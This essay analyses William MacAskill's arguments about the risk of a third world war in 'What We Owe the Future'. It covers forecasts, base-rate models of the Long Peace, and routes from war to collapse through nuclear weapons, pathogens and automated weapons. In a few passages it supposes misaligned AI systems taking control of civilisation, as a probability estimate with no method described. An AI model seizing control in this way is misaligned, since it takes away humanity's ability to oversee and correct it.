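# William MacAskill on the risk of a third world war in "What We Owe the Future"

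## What the book argues about great-power war

In *What We Owe the Future* (2022), William MacAskill argues for longtermism, the view that making the long-term future go better is one of the most important moral tasks of the present. MacAskill is a Scottish philosopher who helped found effective altruism, a movement of people who use evidence and reason to try to help others as much as possible. Only a modest part of the book is about war, but he treats a war between great powers as a serious possibility this century and thinks it could make several worse disasters more likely, including human extinction.

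MacAskill summarised the case for longtermism in three sentences when Rob Wiblin interviewed him in August 2022 for 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation that MacAskill co-founded: future people matter morally, there could be enormous numbers of them, and people alive now can make a difference to the world they will live in. By his low estimate, roughly a thousand people are still to come for every person alive today if humanity lasts about as long as a typical mammal species. He does not claim that the long-term future matters more than anything else. He calls that stronger view "strong longtermism", and he told Wiblin that he was less happy to defend it in public.

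MacAskill sees two ways to improve the long-term future. One is to ensure survival, by preventing extinction or the permanent collapse of civilisation. The other is to change civilisation's trajectory, so that life goes better for however long civilisation lasts. The trajectory change that worries him most is the lock-in of bad values. Value lock-in is an event that makes one value system, or one set of them, persist for an extremely long time. A war could kill enough people to end civilisation, or it could determine whose values persist afterwards.

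MacAskill discusses great-power war mostly in relation to survival. Chapter 5, on extinction, moves from asteroids to engineered pathogens and then to war. In the *End Notes* to What We Owe The Future, nineteen of that chapter's eighty-seven notes are for the passage on war. Chapter 6, on the collapse of civilisation, covers nuclear war.

Founders Pledge's *Great power conflict report*, a guide for philanthropic donors, defines a great power as a state with global interests and the military strength to defend them against its rivals. In this century that means the United States and China, and potentially India and Russia. A great-power war is direct fighting between two or more such states, so arming one side in another country's war does not count. A third world war would be a very large great-power war. According to Scientific American's *‘Longtermism’ Movement Misses the Importance of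 War*, MacAskill focuses on great powers that have nuclear arms or bioweapons.

### The steps of the argument

MacAskill begins with the Long Peace, the period since 1945 without a large direct war between great powers. He thinks luck may explain much of it, whereas the psychologist Steven Pinker and others see in it a lasting decline in violence. In the notes to What We Owe The Future, he cites a list of at least twenty-five close calls during the Cold War and statistical work showing that a peace this long could have happened even if the yearly risk of war had never fallen.

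MacAskill next discusses power transitions, periods in which a rising state catches up with or overtakes the dominant one. He relies on the political scientist Greg Cashman, who found that serious great-power crises have tended to cluster in these periods. Cashman stresses quarrels over prestige and status, which a rising state may feel it has earned and the dominant one may not want to share, so the dispute need not be about territory or money. MacAskill also cautions that some evidence suggests future transitions may lower the risk of war.

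Some states also have disputes that have already turned violent. MacAskill's example is the 2020 border clash between India and China, in which India reported twenty deaths and one report, citing US intelligence, put the Chinese dead at thirty-five. Most of the casualties fell from a high mountain pass while fighting in the dark. The clash fits another of Cashman's findings, that wars between states almost always involve neighbours and that territorial disputes are the issue most likely to spark them. It fits power transition theory less well, because the theory applies most clearly to the rivalry between the United States and China, which share no border. MacAskill's evidence therefore points to at least two different wars, and a reason to expect one is not automatically a reason to expect the other.

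MacAskill considers trade as one of the things that might hold states back from war, though he notes that scholars dispute how much economic ties make war less likely.

Weapons also keep getting deadlier, and MacAskill thinks automation, biotechnology and military science will very likely push the trend further. The last step of the argument connects war with the other dangers in the book. According to one reader's chapter notes, posted as *What We Owe The Future*, great-power war increases the risks from AI and bioweapons. Founders Pledge similarly say that competition between the great powers affects how states develop and govern new technologies and whether they can cooperate on global problems.

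MacAskill names engineered pathogens, automated weaponry and technology nobody has invented yet as the main sources of the risk that civilisation ends this century. He does not include nuclear weapons in that list. In his account, war is dangerous largely because of what it might lead states to build or release.

In *The Case for Longtermism*, a New York Times essay published the month the book came out, MacAskill wrote that "some experts" put the chance of a third world war by 2070 at over 20 percent. He did not name the experts or say whether he agreed with them.

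### The credences

MacAskill gives his own probabilities in an endnote to chapter 2, numbered 2.22. He calls them credences, meaning subjective probabilities: how confident he personally is that something is true or will happen. The note has no credence for a great-power war as such. It does have these:

| Outcome | MacAskill's credence |
|---|---|
| A catastrophe this century with billions dead | 10 percent |
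| A catastrophe this century that returns humanity to preindustrial technology | around 1 percent |
| Recovery from that second kind of catastrophe | 95 percent or more; below 90 percent if the easily accessible fossil fuels are gone |
| The end of civilisation this century, leaving out AI takeover | between 0.1 and 1 percent |
| AI takeover this century | around 3 percent |
| Value lock-in this century | more than 10 percent |
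| Value lock-in at any time, if civilisation has not ended first | more than 80 percent |

MacAskill uses "the end of civilisation" to mean extinction or a collapse with no recovery. He separately counts AI takeover, in which AI systems misaligned with human preferences take control of civilisation.

The 10 percent chance of a catastrophe is one of four estimates for how the century might go. The other three are 35 percent for economic stagnation, 30 percent for faster-than-exponential growth and 25 percent for continued exponential growth. The 10 percent is not a forecast of a third world war, because other catastrophes could also kill billions and a third world war might kill fewer.

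MacAskill thinks civilisation is resilient. On his figures, at most about one in ten catastrophes that kill billions would also end civilisation. The chance of falling to preindustrial technology and then failing to recover is at most 0.05 percent (1 percent times 5 percent) with today's natural resources, and would be a little above 0.1 percent if the accessible fossil fuels were gone.

Value lock-in is far more probable on these numbers, and MacAskill also thinks more is at stake in it. He puts the expected value of civilisation's continuation at less than 1 percent of the value of the best future humanity could feasibly achieve. If that best future is worth 100 units, saving civilisation from certain destruction gains less than one unit, while steering a surviving civilisation onto the best path gains more than 99. He therefore writes that trajectory changes have over a hundred times the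 potential upside of safeguarding civilisation, though he adds that it is often less clear how to make progress on them. His chapter treats war mainly as a threat to survival, yet by his own accounting its greatest harm could be its effect on which values last, and he gives no figure for that effect.

MacAskill says his credences come with "extraordinary amounts of uncertainty" and thinks one could very reasonably hold very different views. He acknowledges that many of the claims are still vague, giving "misaligned with human preferences" as an example. He also expected to disagree with several of the numbers by the time the book came out. He published them so that engaged readers could compare his views with other people's and see why he chose the topics he did. The numbers are best read as a rough ranking of worries, and the calculations here only test whether that ranking is consistent.

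### What "a hot or cold war" covers

Right after the figure for AI takeover, MacAskill writes that most of the risk we face comes from scenarios with "a hot or cold war between great powers". This is his strongest claim about war's importance, but its exact meaning is hard to determine.

Including cold wars makes the claim much easier to accept. A cold war is a long hostile rivalry without direct fighting, and it is more plausible that one will happen this century, or has already begun, than that the great powers will fight each other directly. If a cold war is very likely anyway, most of the risk will come from scenarios that include one, whether or not it causes any of the risk.

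Let *w* be the chance that the century contains a great-power war, and let *r* be how many times likelier disaster is with such a war than without one. The share of the risk that falls in war scenarios is then *wr* / (*wr* + 1 − *w*), which is more than half whenever *r* is greater than (1 − *w*) / *w*. If cold wars count and *w* is, say, 60 percent, the claim holds even at *r* = 1, where war makes no difference to the risk, so it could be true of any sufficiently common state of the world. If only hot wars count and *w* is 20 percent, close to the figure in MacAskill's essay, *r* has to exceed 4, which would be a striking claim about how dangerous war is.

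The forecaster Eli Lifland pointed out the problem soon after publication, in *My take on What We Owe the Future*. He granted that the sentence "may be technically true" for someone who thinks a war between the United States and China is more than 50 percent likely soon, a view he found perhaps reasonable "with a loose definition of cold war". But he thought it gave readers the wrong impression of how an AI takeover would most probably happen.

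Lifland assumes that "the risk we face" includes AI takeover, but MacAskill's wording leaves that open. The paragraph opens with the risk of the end of civilisation and mentions takeover only to exclude it from the total. If "the risk" means that total, the claim is that war scenarios account for more than half of a risk between 0.1 and 1 percent. If it means everything mentioned so far in the paragraph, the total is between 3.1 and 4 percent, and most of it is AI takeover. War scenarios could then make up the majority only if they also included at least a third of the takeover risk, or nearly half if the other risks are at the bottom of MacAskill's range. That is a substantive view about AI, and MacAskill doesn't argue for it in the note. The phrase might even include bad value lock-in, which is mentioned in the previous paragraph.

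The wider reading seems a little more natural, since "the risk we face" is a broad phrase and the takeover figure comes just before it. MacAskill's comparison of himself with Toby Ord also gives the wider reading some support.

### The comparison with Ord

Ord, a friend and colleague of MacAskill's, wrote *The Precipice*, a book about existential risks, which threaten to destroy humanity's long-term potential. He puts the total risk over the next century at about one in six. MacAskill describes their worldviews as broadly very similar but says that, among other differences, he is more concerned about a great-power war than Ord is.

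According to 80,000 Hours' *Toby Ord on the precipice and humanity's potential futures*, Ord thinks that war between great powers effectively accounts for over one percentage point of the existential risk in the next hundred years. He assesses war much as global health researchers assess smoking, by asking how much of the total risk would disappear if that factor were removed.

Ord's figure for war alone is therefore higher than the top of MacAskill's range for the end of civilisation from every cause except AI takeover. If MacAskill's claim about hot and cold wars covered only that range, he would assign war less risk than Ord does while calling himself the more worried of the two. If it also covers AI takeover, more than 1.5 percentage points of risk fall in war scenarios, and his comparison with Ord makes more sense. This doesn't settle what the claim covers, because MacAskill may simply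 think war is more likely than Ord does, or he may be thinking of war's share of the total risk. That share is over half for him and roughly a seventeenth for Ord, if Ord's estimate is not far above one point. The two totals also measure different things, since Ord's category is wider than the end of civilisation.

MacAskill calls these differences "inside baseball". He thinks the biggest is about how good the future is likely to be. Ord thinks that if humanity avoids major catastrophe for the next few centuries, it has roughly an even chance of coming close to the best possible future, while MacAskill thinks the odds are much lower. A war that ended civilisation would therefore destroy far more expected value on Ord's view than on MacAskill's, although MacAskill worries more about such a war.

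## How likely is a great-power war this century?

MacAskill does not estimate the probability of a great-power war itself, so anyone assessing whether his worry is justified has to use other people's estimates. Those estimates depend mostly on how one explains the Long Peace. The durable-peace hypothesis is that lasting changes since 1945 have made a great-power war less likely, while the constant-risk hypothesis is that the yearly chance has not changed and the world has been fairly lucky.

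The estimates are also for different events. A border war between China and India that killed a few thousand soldiers would be a great-power war but hardly a third world war. Even the length of the Long Peace depends on which kind of war one counts. American and Chinese soldiers fought each other in Korea until 1953, so if China already counted as a great power, the last great-power war ended eight years after the last world war.

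### Why the peace might last

The historian John Lewis Gaddis coined the phrase "Long Peace" in 1986. Pinker set out his case for a lasting decline in violence in *The Better Angels of Our Nature* (2011), and the political scientists John Mueller and Azar Gat have made similar points, as MacAskill records in the notes to *What We Owe the Future*. If they are right, the wars of earlier centuries are a poor guide to this century, because great powers now have more to lose and less to gain from war.

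Nuclear deterrence is probably the best reason to agree with them. A leader who attacks another nuclear power risks losing dozens of cities within hours, and no disputed province is worth that. Cashman reports that most scholars think nuclear weapons vastly reduce the chance of war between two states that both have them. But India and Pakistan fought a small war in 1999 and clashed again in May 2025, so the chance isn't zero. Cashman also finds that nuclear states still start crises and skirmishes with each other, though they seem to stop them earlier.

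A related argument is that a taboo discourages leaders from using nuclear weapons. The political scientist Nina Tannenwald traces it to popular revulsion and to leaders' own inhibitions. The United States lost in Vietnam and the Soviet Union lost in Afghanistan without using nuclear weapons. But the taboo is a weaker reason than deterrence to expect peace, and the two partly conflict. The taboo makes a war less likely to turn nuclear, so a leader who trusts it has less to fear from starting a conventional war. In *A vision and policy agenda for a safer world*, Michael O'Hanlon warns against complacency about the taboo, even after eighty years.

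Trade may also lower the risk of war. According to 80,000 Hours' *Great power conflict*, by the researcher Stephen Clare, states that trade heavily have more to lose by fighting, and the value of world exports grew almost thirtyfold between 1950 and 2014. In 2003, the political scientists Bruce Russett and John Oneal reported that moving a pair of countries from the 10th to the 90th percentile of economic interdependence cuts their risk of a fatal dispute by 32 percent. They thought that growing trade between the United States and China had cut those countries' risk by 27 percent.

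A cut of that size is too small to explain the Long Peace, since it would only lower a yearly risk of 2 percent to about 1.5 percent. The true effect may be even smaller, because countries that trade a lot also tend to be richer, more democratic and members of the same international organisations, so it is hard to tell whether trade or one of these other factors keeps them at peace. World trade was also at a record high just before the First World War. O'Hanlon points out that wealth gives states a reason to keep the peace but also the means to fight.

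The spread of democracy gives only limited reason to expect peace between great powers. Democracies almost never fight each other, and their share of the world's countries has risen from under 10 percent in 1945 to about half. That helps to explain why western Europe is peaceful, but not why the United States and the Soviet Union never fought, and it gives little reassurance about China or Russia.

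### Why the risk might be unchanged

Bear Braumoeller, a scholar of international relations, made the fullest case for constant risk in *Only the Dead* (2019). His basic calculation is short. Suppose the chance of a major war is 2 percent every year, whatever happened the year before. Each year then has a 98 percent chance of passing peacefully, and the chance of seventy peaceful years in a row is 0.98 multiplied by itself seventy times:

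0.98^70 ≈ 0.24

So even if nothing had changed since 1945, there would have been about a one in four chance of seventy years of peace. The statisticians Pasquale Cirillo and Nassim Taleb (2016) likewise showed that long peaceful periods are compatible with a constant risk. Most wars are small, and enormous ones are so rare that a long gap between them is little evidence that the risk has fallen.

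The 2 percent comes from counts of past wars. The political scientist Jack Levy found ten "general wars" in five centuries, or two per century, meaning wars that involved at least two-thirds of the great powers and killed more than 1,000 soldiers per million people. The average across seven studies that Levy compared was 1.5 per century. These were huge wars, so the 2 percent refers to something close to a world war.

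Smaller great-power wars must have been at least as common as world wars, and counting them makes the peace harder to attribute to luck. For example, if the old rate for any great-power war was 4 percent a year and had not changed, the chance of avoiding one from 1953 to 2022 was only about 6 percent. The evidence for a durable peace may therefore be stronger for great-power wars in general than for world wars.

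Braumoeller also looked at smaller conflicts, which happen often enough to reveal a trend. He counted how often two states used force against each other, relative to the number of pairs that could plausibly fight. He found no steady decline since the early nineteenth century. By this measure the Cold War was more violent than any other period apart from the world wars, and the rate dropped only around 2000.

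That finding deserves less weight than the seventy-year calculation because its early data cover mostly Europe. Braumoeller used the Correlates of War, a standard dataset that begins in 1816. For the years before 1920, it counts a country as a state only if it had more than 500,000 people and diplomatic missions with Britain and France. It therefore starts with just 23 states, nearly all of them European, whereas another dataset with looser rules counts 135. Europe was also unusually peaceful in the decades after Napoleon, so comparing Europe in that period with the whole world after 1945 could easily hide a global decline in war.

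The second argument for constant risk is that the causes of war remain. States still compete without a world government to enforce their agreements, and fallible people still lead them. Clare recounts that on 27 October 1962, near the peak of the Cuban Missile Crisis, the pilot of an American U-2 spy plane made a navigation error near the North Pole and strayed into Soviet airspace. Soviet fighters went up to intercept him, and American fighters with nuclear weapons went up to protect him. He noticed his mistake and left before they met. Close calls like this make it hard to believe that deterrence had reduced the risk to almost nothing, though they can't show that the risk was as high as before 1945.

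### Putting numbers on the disagreement

Braumoeller's calculation shows that the Long Peace could have been luck, but not that it was, since a lower risk of war would have made the same peace more likely. Someone unsure which explanation is right can still estimate the probability of a great-power war by giving weight to both.

To illustrate with simple numbers, suppose the yearly chance of a great-power war is either 2 percent (constant risk) or 0.5 percent (durable peace), and that someone initially finds the two equally plausible. That person then takes into account the 77 years of peace from 1945 to 2022.

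| | 2 percent a year | 0.5 percent a year |
|---|---|---|
| Credence at the start | 50 percent | 50 percent |
| Chance of 77 peaceful years | 21 percent | 68 percent |
| Credence after 77 peaceful years | 24 percent | 76 percent |
| Chance of war from 2022 to 2100 | 79 percent | 32 percent |

The third row follows from the second because 21 / (21 + 68) is about 24 percent. Weighting the last row by the new credences gives 0.24 × 79 + 0.76 × 32, or about 43 percent. Without taking the peace into account, the answer would be about 56 percent.

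The 77 years of peace are only limited evidence against a constant 2 percent annual risk of war. Even if war were impossible, 77 peaceful years would be less than five times as likely as they are at that rate. Someone who starts out thinking constant risk is as likely as not should therefore still give it at least a 17 percent chance.

The choice of the lower rate matters more. Reducing it from 0.5 to 0.1 percent cuts the chance of war by 2100 from 43 to about 21 percent, and the historical record provides little basis for choosing between those two rates. This is the weakest point of any such model. People who believe in a durable peace have to use their views on deterrence and trade to estimate how durable it is.

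Clare made a similar calculation in 2022. He started with 65 percent credence in constant risk and assumed that a durable peace would cut the old rate of war by 80 percent. The years of peace lowered his credence in constant risk to 35 percent, and he arrived at a 45 percent chance of a direct great-power war by 2100. With different starting credences, the result ranged from 35 to 55 percent, a range he thought was probably too narrow. He separately put the chance of a war as bad as the Second World War or worse at about 10 percent.

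Five forecasters from the group Samotsvety considered the same questions and put the chance of a great-power war this century at 23.5 percent, about half of Clare's figure. They gave a higher chance, 25 percent, to a war as bad as the Second World War. These figures would be inconsistent if both covered only great-power wars, because the first would already include any war counted in the second. The forecasters said they weren't sure whether the question covered only great powers.

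All of these models treat each year as independent of the last, although a crisis in one year affects the next. They risk counting the same evidence twice, because people came up with many of the explanations for the peace after noticing that it had lasted. They also treat 2026 like 1996, when Russia was weak and China was far poorer. An average over five centuries doesn't reflect such changes. O'Hanlon thinks the likelihood of war was low in the 1990s and has risen since, as great-power rivalry and territorial disputes returned.

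### Rising powers and disputed borders

Power transition theory, which the political scientist A. F. K. Organski introduced in 1958, is one attempt to identify when the risk is high. It underlies MacAskill's concern about China overtaking the United States. A power transition can lead to war through the quarrels over status that Cashman describes, and also through what the economist Chris Blattman calls a commitment problem. Two states may be able to strike a fair bargain today, but the rising one may no longer accept it once it is stronger. If the dominant state expects this, it may prefer to fight while it still has the advantage.

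In *Destined for War*, the political scientist Graham Allison counts 16 power transitions and finds that 12 ended in war. According to *War with China contrasting visions*, Allison thinks a war between the United States and China is "much more likely than most of us are willing to allow". Clare notes that most other analyses find a smaller effect, and that the rate of war depends on what counts as a transition.

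MacAskill is more careful than Allison. In note 5.66 he says that estimates of how often transitions lead to conflict vary with the data and method but go as high as 50 percent. He cautions that future transitions may lower the risk, and he also concedes that some researchers think the danger lies in two states being about equally strong, however they got there. If those researchers are right, the risk would last as long as China and the United States were roughly equal and would fall if either took a clear lead, so the moment when China overtakes the United States would have no special importance.

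It isn't even obvious when China overtakes the United States. China's economy is probably already larger than America's after adjusting for local prices, so by that measure China has overtaken it without a war. At market exchange rates, that is still some way off. Josh Lipsky and Jessie Yin of the Atlantic Council, a think tank in Washington, calculate that at 2025 growth rates China would pass the United States in 2041. They were commenting on *Welcome to 2036*, a survey by Aylward, Engelke and colleagues (2026) in which 58 percent of the experts expected China to be the leading economic power by 2036. Power transition theory gives a reason to worry about the next few decades, but it doesn't help much in estimating the probability of war.

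In the Stimson Center's *Arne Westad* (2026), an interview about his book *The Coming Storm*, the historian Arne Westad says the present resembles the years before the First World War more than it does the Cold War. If he is right, the Cold War's peaceful end is less reassuring, because a rivalry between two blocs is easier to manage than one among several powers. Unlike in 1914, however, the powers now have nuclear weapons.

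The 2020 clash between China and India, MacAskill's example of a live dispute, fits Cashman's pattern about neighbours and territory, as well as two others. Wars disproportionately involve long-standing rivals and usually follow earlier military disputes, and China and India fought a border war in 1962 and had further deadly skirmishes in 2020 and 2021. The pattern about neighbours is weaker evidence of danger than it may seem, because most neighbours never fight, even though by one count 88 percent of the wars between 1816 and 1980 began between neighbours.

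Other patterns suggest that China and India will avoid a war. Large gaps in power seem to favour peace, and in 2021 China spent almost four times as much on its military as India did. Both also have nuclear weapons. These did not prevent the deadly clash between them, but it stopped far short of war. The highest reported losses on both sides add up to about 55 soldiers, and scholars usually require 1,000 battle deaths before they call a conflict a war.

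### What forecasters and experts expect

Forecasters can take present conditions into account, which base rates can't do. In 2023 Clare put the chance of a great-power war before 2050 at about one in three, counting any war with at least one of the United States, China, Russia or India on each side and at least 1,000 battle deaths in a year. His earlier model implies only about 22 percent by 2050, so he has presumably raised his estimate to account for worsening relations between these states. He stresses that the figure isn't a forecast of a third world war. In *Great power conflict problem profile summary and highlights* he gives a 30 to 40 percent chance of any direct conflict between great powers before 2050, and a 10 percent chance of a war one could reasonably call World War III.

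MacAskill's notes refer readers to Metaculus, a forecasting website that combines its users' predictions. Its question *Will there be a "World War Three" before 2050?* counts only a war that kills more than ten million people and involves countries with over 30 percent of the world's economic output or over half its population. According to *Mantic Monday 4/18/22* (2022), the forecast rose from 20 to 22 percent between March and April 2022, soon after Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine. It was back at 20 percent in March 2023 and at 22 percent again in November 2026, with about 3,300 forecasters by then.

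The forecast is 22 percent, as it was in April 2022, but it now implies a higher annual risk because less time remains before 2050. If the risk is spread evenly over the remaining years, it has risen from about 0.9 percent a year to about 1.1 percent, roughly half of Braumoeller's 2 percent.

These are the main estimates, with the two kinds of war kept apart:

| Event | Deadline | Probability | Forecaster and date |
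|---|---|---|---|
| **Any great-power war** | | | |
| Direct war between great powers | 2100 | 45 percent | Clare, 2022 |
| At least 1,000 battle deaths in a year | 2050 | about one in three | 80,000 Hours, 2023 |
| War between two of the top ten military spenders | 2048 | 50 percent | Metaculus users, March 2023 |
| **World war** | | | |
| As bad as the Second World War or worse | 2100 | about 10 percent | Clare, 2022 |
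| A war one could reasonably call World War III | 2050 | 10 percent | Clare, 2023 |
| More than ten million deaths, with large countries involved | 2050 | 22 percent | Metaculus, November 2026 |

Clare's model estimated the chance of a great-power war by 2050, while the Metaculus question he compared it with is about a war with over ten million deaths. He thought the two forecasts agreed because both gave a little over 20 percent. His estimate for a world war before 2050 is 10 percent, half the Metaculus forecast. The Metaculus figure for wars between top military spenders is high partly because its definition is loose. The top ten include countries that few people would call great powers, and 250 casualties can be enough if one side also occupies territory.

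Forecasts for particular pairs of countries are also fairly high. In June 2023, 80,000 Hours reported a 17 percent chance of a war between the United States and China before 2035, and a 19 percent chance of one between China and India. If those risks were independent, the chance of at least one such war by 2035 would be about 33 percent, which already matches what Clare expected by 2050. The forecast for a war between the United States and Russia before 2050 was 20 percent in June 2023, but by October 2025 it had fallen to 10 percent on the question that Stevens (2021) posed in *Will there be a US-Russia war before 2050?*

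Expert surveys seem more pessimistic. Aylward and colleagues surveyed 447 strategists and foresight specialists from 72 countries in November and December 2025. More than 40 percent expected that within ten years there would be a world war, described in the survey as a multifront conflict among great powers. The Atlantic Council's *Welcome to 2035* (2025) had found 40 percent a year earlier. But these figures are the share of respondents who expected a war, not the probability of one. If every respondent had put the chance at 45 percent and answered yes or no accordingly, none would have said they expected a war.

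An older survey by the Project for the Study of the 21st Century asked fifty experts for the probability of certain conflicts in the following twenty years. Their median answers were 20 percent for a conflict between NATO and Russia, 12.5 percent for China and India, and 10 percent for the United States and China. Clare is sceptical of these figures because the organisers did not identify the experts or say exactly what would count as a conflict.

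Among the experts in the newer survey who expected a world war, 43 percent thought it would start over Taiwan or in the East or South China Sea, 25 percent in Eastern Europe and 13 percent in the Middle East. Seventy percent of all respondents expected China to try to take Taiwan by force within ten years, up from 50 percent two years before. Only 22 percent expected a state or terrorist group to use a nuclear weapon in that time. If the same people answered both questions, nearly half of those who expected a world war, if not more, thought the great powers would fight it without nuclear weapons.

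## Could such a war end civilisation?

A great-power war could be terrible without coming close to ending civilisation. The Second World War killed 66 million people, about 3 percent of humanity, according to 80,000 Hours. A war that killed a billion people would be fifteen times as deadly, and one that killed everybody would be more than a hundred times as deadly. A war between these extremes could cause a collapse in which the survivors lose industrial society and later rebuild it, so even a war that killed billions might not end civilisation in MacAskill's sense.

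### Routes from war to catastrophe

Nuclear weapons could kill tens or hundreds of millions of people within hours. In the notes to What We Owe the Future, MacAskill cites the researcher Luisa Rodriguez, who estimated 51 million deaths in an all-out war between Russia and NATO with current arsenals. A death toll in the billions would probably require a nuclear winter, in which smoke from burning cities rises high into the atmosphere, blocks sunlight and makes harvests fail.

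Scientists have argued about nuclear winter since the 1980s, and some models show much less cooling than others. Rodriguez estimated that if the more alarming models are right, a nuclear exchange between the United States and Russia would have about an 11 percent chance of causing a severe nuclear winter. Clare prefers an estimate of around 5 percent because the models are disputed. Even in a severe nuclear winter, some regions would have surplus food at first. Australian farms, for example, produce about six times as many calories as Australians eat. 80,000 Hours put the direct risk of an existential catastrophe from nuclear weapons at only about 0.01 percent over the next hundred years.

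Engineered pathogens could do more damage because a disease spreads by itself. In his notes, MacAskill combines three Metaculus forecasts from November 2021 into a 0.6 percent chance that an engineered pandemic, whether or not it results from war, kills at least 95 percent of humanity by 2100. Fear of war gives states a reason to build biological weapons, which may offer some of the deterrence of a nuclear arsenal for much less money and are harder to monitor from abroad. The Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention in 1972 but kept developing them for decades, and accidental releases from its facilities killed dozens of people.

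A highly contagious pathogen would probably also kill the attacker's own people, so a deliberate release makes little sense except as a bluff gone wrong or the last resort of a losing state. An accidental release from a laboratory seems more likely, and it could happen without a war.

MacAskill also lists automated weaponry among the main sources of risk, but says he had no space to discuss it. The basic idea dates back to the Cold War, when the Soviet Union devised a system known as the "Dead Hand" that would allow a nuclear counterstrike even if an American attack had destroyed its command centres. In 2025 and 2026, both sides in Ukraine were using drones that could steer themselves into a target after jamming had cut the link to the pilot, though a person usually still chose the target. 80,000 Hours treats AI control of large groups of lethal weapons as a future development whose timing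 is unclear.

It's hard to see how automated weapons could kill everyone by themselves, since people would have to build, supply and deploy them in enormous numbers. The more plausible danger is that machines could fight faster than people can follow, turning a skirmish into a nuclear war before anyone has time to negotiate. AI might also help states invent other weapons. These are reasons for concern, but MacAskill's list depends on the claim that automated weapons threaten civilisation more than nuclear weapons do, and they don't establish that.

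Hostility between great powers could also stop them from cooperating against other dangers, even if they never fight. In 2022 China withdrew from climate talks with the United States in protest at American actions over Taiwan, and Russia's delegation reportedly hampered efforts to strengthen the Biological Weapons Convention. The size of this effect is very uncertain. But rivalry may lead states to develop better defences, and a divided world is less likely to make the same policy mistake everywhere.

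### How large a war could grow

MacAskill cites the historian Ian Morris's estimate that war-making capacity rose fifty- to a hundredfold in the twentieth century. This capacity is the number of fighters a society can field, adjusted for their weapons, speed, defences and supplies. Morris calls his figures guesswork, and they do not measure deaths. Genghis Khan's armies killed nearly a tenth of humanity without modern weapons, though it took them two decades. The number of nuclear warheads has also fallen, from more than 64,000 in 1986 to around 10,000.

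Braumoeller looked instead at how wars escalate, and found no evidence that the process had changed. Even if wars have become rarer since 1945, those that do start may be as likely to escalate as before. MacAskill quotes him saying that he considered ending his chapter on the subject with "We're all going to die". Braumoeller thought it quite possible that a war deadlier than the two world wars would happen within his readers' lifetimes.

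The record of past wars shows why he was worried. Of the 95 wars between states in the Correlates of War data, the median war killed 8,000 soldiers, but the mean was 334,000. The Second World War accounts for more than half of all the battle deaths. Braumoeller described this pattern with a power law, in which a war ten times as large is always less likely by the same factor. That factor is about three for these wars, so a war that killed eight billion people would be about a third as likely as one that killed 800 million.

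Leaders may not see such a war coming. *Alternative Futures Following a Great Power War* (Priebe, Frederick and colleagues, 2023), a RAND Corporation study for the US Air Force, covers ten great-power wars, from the Crimean War to the Korean War. In all ten, politicians and military planners were wrong about critical aspects of the coming war. In July 1914 the European powers expected to finish the war by Christmas. In 1950 Stalin and Kim Il Sung assumed that the United States would not defend South Korea, and the United States then failed to predict that China would join the war.

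The planners' mistakes included expecting a bigger war than the one that followed. In a companion volume with the same title, Evans (2023) sets out the ten cases, including Austria's war with Prussia in 1866. Austrian and French planners expected a long struggle, but Prussia won in six weeks, much as its own planners had hoped. The study covers only wars that happened. Leaders who correctly foresaw a disaster may have backed down, so ten failures out of ten don't mean that leaders always misjudge war. The record still makes it hard to rely on them to stop a war before it gets out of control.

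A modern great-power war could stay limited. Priebe and colleagues wrote four scenarios for wars between the United States and China or Russia, each lasting three to eight months. In one, China demonstrates a nuclear weapon to end the war, and in another, Russia and the United States both use small nuclear weapons without destroying each other's cities. These are possibilities rather than forecasts, since the Air Force had asked for wars that stopped short of a devastating nuclear exchange.

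### Whether the survivors would recover

MacAskill gives civilisation at least a 95 percent chance of recovering from a collapse to preindustrial technology, based on how resilient societies have been. He uses Hiroshima as an example. The bomb was about 1,500 times as powerful as the largest conventional bomb of the war, yet by 1955 the city had 357,000 people, more than the highest estimate of its population before the attack. The Bank of Japan's Hiroshima branch allowed some withdrawals within days, although most of its records had burnt and it had to take customers at their word. MacAskill also notes that large parts of the city were still in ruins years later, and that some services that returned quickly had been outside the blast area.

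Hiroshima's recovery is weak evidence that the world could recover from a global collapse, because the rest of Japan could help rebuild the city. Western Europe also had help after 1945, when the United States spent about $150 billion in today's money on the Marshall Plan. The damage from a much larger war could cost tens of trillions of dollars to repair, and fewer countries would be able to pay.

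MacAskill's stronger argument is that survivors would not have to start from nothing. If 99 percent of people died, about 80 million would remain, roughly as many as were alive in 2500 BC. They would inherit domesticated crops and much of what humanity has written down. Countries that have no defence pact with a nuclear power, and so might escape attack, have at least 230,000 libraries. The coal accessible by surface mining in 2010 held slightly more energy than all the fossil fuels people used between 1800 and 1980, so survivors should have fuel for a second industrial revolution unless people burn it first.

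The comparison with 2500 BC has a flaw, which MacAskill credits Matthew van der Merwe with pointing out. A small population that is growing is not in the same position as one that has just lost almost everybody. By analogy, MacAskill was healthy at twenty kilograms when he was six, but would die if he shrank to that weight now.

Rodriguez's work suggests that extinction would still be unlikely. Suppose 800,000 people survived in 80 separate groups, and each group had a 90 percent chance of dying out. If the groups' fates were independent, the chance that all of them died out would be 0.9^80, or about 1 in 4,600. But a nuclear winter or a lasting pandemic could threaten every group at once, which would make the risk higher.

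Civilisation might also recover and then collapse again, so its chance of surviving in the long run is lower than the 95 percent chance of recovering once. In note 6.114, MacAskill imagines someone with 90 percent credence that the chance of collapse in a century at today's technology is 1 percent, and 10 percent credence that it is 40 percent. Overall, this person puts the chance of collapse at about 5 percent. If civilisation then collapsed, they should become 82 percent confident in the 40 percent estimate and put the chance of a second collapse after recovery at about 33 percent. MacAskill says that more realistic starting credences would produce a smaller increase.

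### Putting numbers on the danger

In 2022 Clare built a model of the routes from great-power rivalry to existential disaster and arrived at a total risk of 1 to 2 percent before 2100. More than 99 percent of it came from powerful new weapons. He gave these rough ranges for each step:

| Step | With a great-power war | Without one |
|---|---|---|
| States invent transformative new weapons | over 50 percent | over 50 percent |
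| Somebody uses or releases them | 30 to 70 percent | 5 to 30 percent |
| The result is an existential catastrophe | 0.5 to 25 percent | 0.1 to 15 percent |

For example, if the model uses a 35 percent chance of war, a 60 percent chance of new weapons, a 50 percent chance of their use and a 10 percent chance of catastrophe, multiplying these gives about 1 percent. Raising only the chance of catastrophe from the bottom of Clare's range to the top raises the result from about 0.05 to 2.6 percent. That chance is the hardest to estimate because it concerns weapons that may not exist yet.

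Clare expected some of his inputs to change tenfold with more research. Several academics he consulted disliked the model, partly because it ignores feedback such as new weapons making states more hostile to each other. The model also leaves out the loss of cooperation, because he found its effect too uncertain to model.

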